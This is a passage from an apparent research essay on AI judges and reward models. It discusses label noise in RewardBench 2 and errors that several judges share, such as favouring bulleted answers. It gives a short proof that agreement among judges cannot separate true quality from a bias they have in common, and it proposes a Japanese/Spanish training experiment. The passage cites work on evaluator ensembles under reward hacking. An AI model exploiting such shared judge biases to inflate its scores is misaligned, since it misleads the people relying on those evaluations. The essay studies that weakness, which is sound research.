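This doesn't show that RewardBench 2 has so many wrong labels. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels and found little change, but they report this check for the small open models, which make so many real mistakes that a few bad labels matter less. Kohli avoided RewardBench 2 because language models had labelled several of its categories. In Kohli's own data, ambiguous items are the more likely problem, since the most common answer may have had only a narrow lead. But even on the items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent judges.

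In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general version of this point for judges that give numerical scores. Random noise in the measure of true quality looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. They recommend measuring quality in two ways with unrelated errors, such as a program that checks answers and a separate judge.

On matters of opinion, a model that disagrees with the labels may not be wrong. Hossain and colleagues also tested the three strongest models on the safety comparisons in PKU-SafeRLHF. The models agreed with the labels only 71% of the time, and their disagreements with the labels correlated at 0.60. The models may make the same mistakes about safety, or they may share a view of safety that the labellers didn't hold.

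### Observations that would separate the explanations

More agreement among the same judges cannot settle which explanation is right. Afrin and Shihab prove this too, and a simplified version of the proof takes only a few lines. Write judge j's score for a response y as

s_j(y) = q(y) + e_j(y)

where q is the true quality and e_j is the judge's error. Now pick any other function h, add it to the quality and subtract it from every judge's error:

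s_j(y) = [q(y) + h(y)] + [e_j(y) − h(y)]

If five judges all give bulleted answers an extra point, bullets may make an answer one point better, or all five judges may overrate bullets by one point. The scores would be the same in either case, even with a hundred judges. Deciding between the two explanations requires evidence from outside the scores or an extra assumption.

Items with a checkable answer can help show why judges agree. If judges agreed only because they had found the right answer, they would rarely make the same mistakes more often than the items' difficulty explains. They often do, so part of their agreement has another cause, unless the answer keys are much worse than they seem. Checkable items also show how reliable a unanimous verdict is, as with Kohli's 90.9%. But that figure may not apply to poems, since judges who agree about arithmetic because it has right answers could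 agree about poetry because they have read the same things.

To find out how much agreement comes from shared training, researchers could train two judges that share none of it. The judges would need different pretraining text and different labellers, and they could not both learn from the same model's outputs. Different samples of the same corpus would not be enough, since they would contain the same patterns. One judge might learn from Japanese text and Japanese readers, and the other from Spanish text and Spanish readers. Both would then judge careful translations of the same stories.

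Suppose two judges trained on the same data with different random seeds agree on 85% of story pairs, while the Japanese and Spanish judges agree on 60%. Chance agreement is 50%, so agreement above chance would fall from 35 points to 10, and shared data would be the most likely source of most of the 35 points. If the Japanese and Spanish judges instead agreed on 80%, shared data could explain very little of the 35 points. The researchers would also have to match the test pairs for length and other superficial features. To find out whether the text or the labels made the difference, they could train two more judges, one on the Japanese text with the Spanish readers' labels and one on the Spanish text with the Japanese readers' labels.

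People outside both labelling groups could then read the pairs on which the Japanese and Spanish judges agree. If readers in, say, Kenya agreed with the judges about as often as with one another, the judges would have learned a preference that extends beyond the people who labelled their data. It might still be a preference that only humans have, but most people want no more than that from a standard for stories. If the Kenyan readers agreed with the judges only half the time, the judges would share something that these readers don't care about, such as a bias from their common network design or a convention among their developers.
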